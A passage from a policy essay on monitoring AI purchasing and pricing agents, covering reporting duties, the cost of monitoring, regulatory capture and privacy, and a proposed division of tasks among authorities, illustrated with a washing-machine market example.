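Supporters of agent-specific reporting can reply that general law works mainly after someone has noticed a harm, and by then the evidence may not exist. Ordinary sales records omit the offers an agent rejected and the base model it runs on. The FSB survey found a similar weakness in finance, where many authorities rely on general reporting about suppliers and operational incidents and find it hard to identify the problems that involve AI.

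General rules that exempt low-risk uses also work poorly when many small losses add up. GFMA wants each firm to decide which uses are material enough to need strong controls. A $25 loss on one purchase looks immaterial to any one firm, but a million such losses would cost shoppers $25 million. GFMA accepts a version of this argument for dependence on a few AI suppliers, which it wants authorities to treat as a risk to the whole system instead of leaving each firm to manage it.

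The two sides are closer on what firms should do internally. GFMA itself asked the FSB to give more attention to monitoring agents while they run and to making their multi-step work auditable. The two sides still disagree about who decides what the records contain and whether anyone outside the firm receives them.

An authority could run an experiment to help settle whether new record-keeping duties are needed. It would choose a past model update known to have caused wrong orders, then give investigators only the records that existing law requires firms to keep. If the investigators could identify most of the affected purchases within a week, new duties would add little. Otherwise, the authority would learn which fields the records lack.

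A reasonable compromise would be to apply the legal duty to any software that sets prices or spends money without a person's approval, and to require a firm to report a base model only if the software has one. This would close the fixed-rule loophole, but many more firms would have to report, because the duty would cover 35% of online sales in the example instead of 5%.

### Cost, capture and surveillance

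Monitoring a single product is rarely worth the cost. Suppose shoppers buy two million washing machines a year, and coordination adds $30 to the price of 2% of them, for a total overcharge of $1.2 million. A five-person team that cost $1 million a year and prevented half the overcharge would cost more than it saved shoppers. If the same team could screen 50 markets like this one, it would save shoppers $30 million a year. This is a strong argument for a shared analysis unit over separate units for each sector.

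The same reporting duty burdens small firms more than large ones. If it costs $5,000 a year, it takes 5% of the revenue of a shop with $100,000 in sales, but 0.01% of the revenue of a retailer with $50 million. Exempting small shops would spare them this cost, but if 2,000 such shops rented the same pricing agent, nobody would report on software that set prices for $200 million of sales. The company that supplies the agent could report for all of them. The law would probably have to require this because, as GFMA notes, even financial institutions may lack the bargaining power to get the terms they want from AI suppliers. A common log format would also help, since firms that use several suppliers' proprietary logging tools have to build separate monitoring for each.

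Regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a particular risk here because AI companies have much of the expertise and data. The FSB's consultation is a small test of this. GFMA objected to the phrase "synthetic employees" in July, and the FSB removed it in October. GFMA also warned against wording that could require human oversight in every case, but the FSB strengthened its recommendations on oversight of agents. This looks more like ordinary consultation than capture. Outsiders can compare GFMA's objections with the FSB's changes because GFMA's letter is public.

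Decisions to drop a case are much harder to check. An authority could publish how many alerts it cleared and why, and have outside experts re-examine a random sample. Auditors need similar checks if the companies they audit choose and pay them, since a harsh auditor may not be hired again.

A monitoring system could also be used to watch shoppers. UK data protection law requires organisations to use only the data they need for a specific purpose, and an authority can usually study coordinated pricing without shoppers' names. The greater danger is that once an authority holds records of what millions of people asked their agents to buy, the police or tax officials may want to use them too. A law that creates the database should state who may search it and for what purpose, and a separate body should inspect the record of searches.

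### Who would do what in the washing-machine market

No country has assigned all the tasks of monitoring a market like this one. The table shows one workable way to divide them, in which firms keep most of the records.

| Task | Who would do it | Limits and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Marketplaces record each sale; agent providers keep requests and offers received; retailers keep costs and pricing logs | A common transaction number links the records, which stay with the firms until an investigator needs them |
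| Analyse | A data unit in the competition authority, using coded sales records and daily error counts | It sees no shoppers' names and publishes only delayed totals |
| Review alerts | The data unit, with a contact at each large firm who knows appliances | Outside experts recheck some of the cleared alerts |
| Investigate | The competition authority for coordinated prices; the consumer authority for steering and hidden charges; the data protection authority for misuse of data | One authority leads each case, and a named official settles disputes over which |
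| Halt trading | A marketplace, for up to 30 minutes and only for the affected product or model version; the competition authority, for longer | The authority must give reasons, and a court can end the halt |

In the first example, ten agent providers together normally make about 50 wrong orders a month, or fewer than two a day. On the day after a faulty base-model update, they make 12. Eight providers see one error each and two see two, which wouldn't alarm most of them. The data unit sees all 12, a total that would occur by chance on fewer than one day in a million. It asks for the model versions and learns that every error came from the new version.

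The unit tells the model's developer, which restores the old version on its own servers. This doesn't change the copies that some providers run themselves, so the marketplaces ask shoppers to confirm any order from an agent that still uses the new version. A reviewer at one provider finds that the new version confuses washing machines with washer-dryers whose model numbers differ by one letter. The providers then search their logs for earlier orders with the same mistake and contact the shoppers.

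A rush of orders needs a faster response. If agents suddenly order one machine at ten times the expected rate, the marketplace pauses sales of that machine and notifies the data unit. The unit then asks the other large marketplaces to pause sales too. The law could make marketplaces less hesitant to do this by protecting them from sellers' claims if they follow published rules and keep the pause short.

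A suspected price agreement takes longer to investigate and doesn't call for a halt in sales. If three retailers raise the price of the machine from $640 to $670 in the same week, stopping sales would leave shoppers unable to buy it. The data unit first checks for public explanations and whether one operator controls several of the sellers. It then passes the case to the competition authority, which orders all three retailers to supply their costs and pricing logs. If the manufacturer's rebate has ended, the authority closes the case and records the reason, so that the next reviewer doesn't repeat the work. If costs haven't changed, it can test how each retailer's agent responds when a rival cuts its price.
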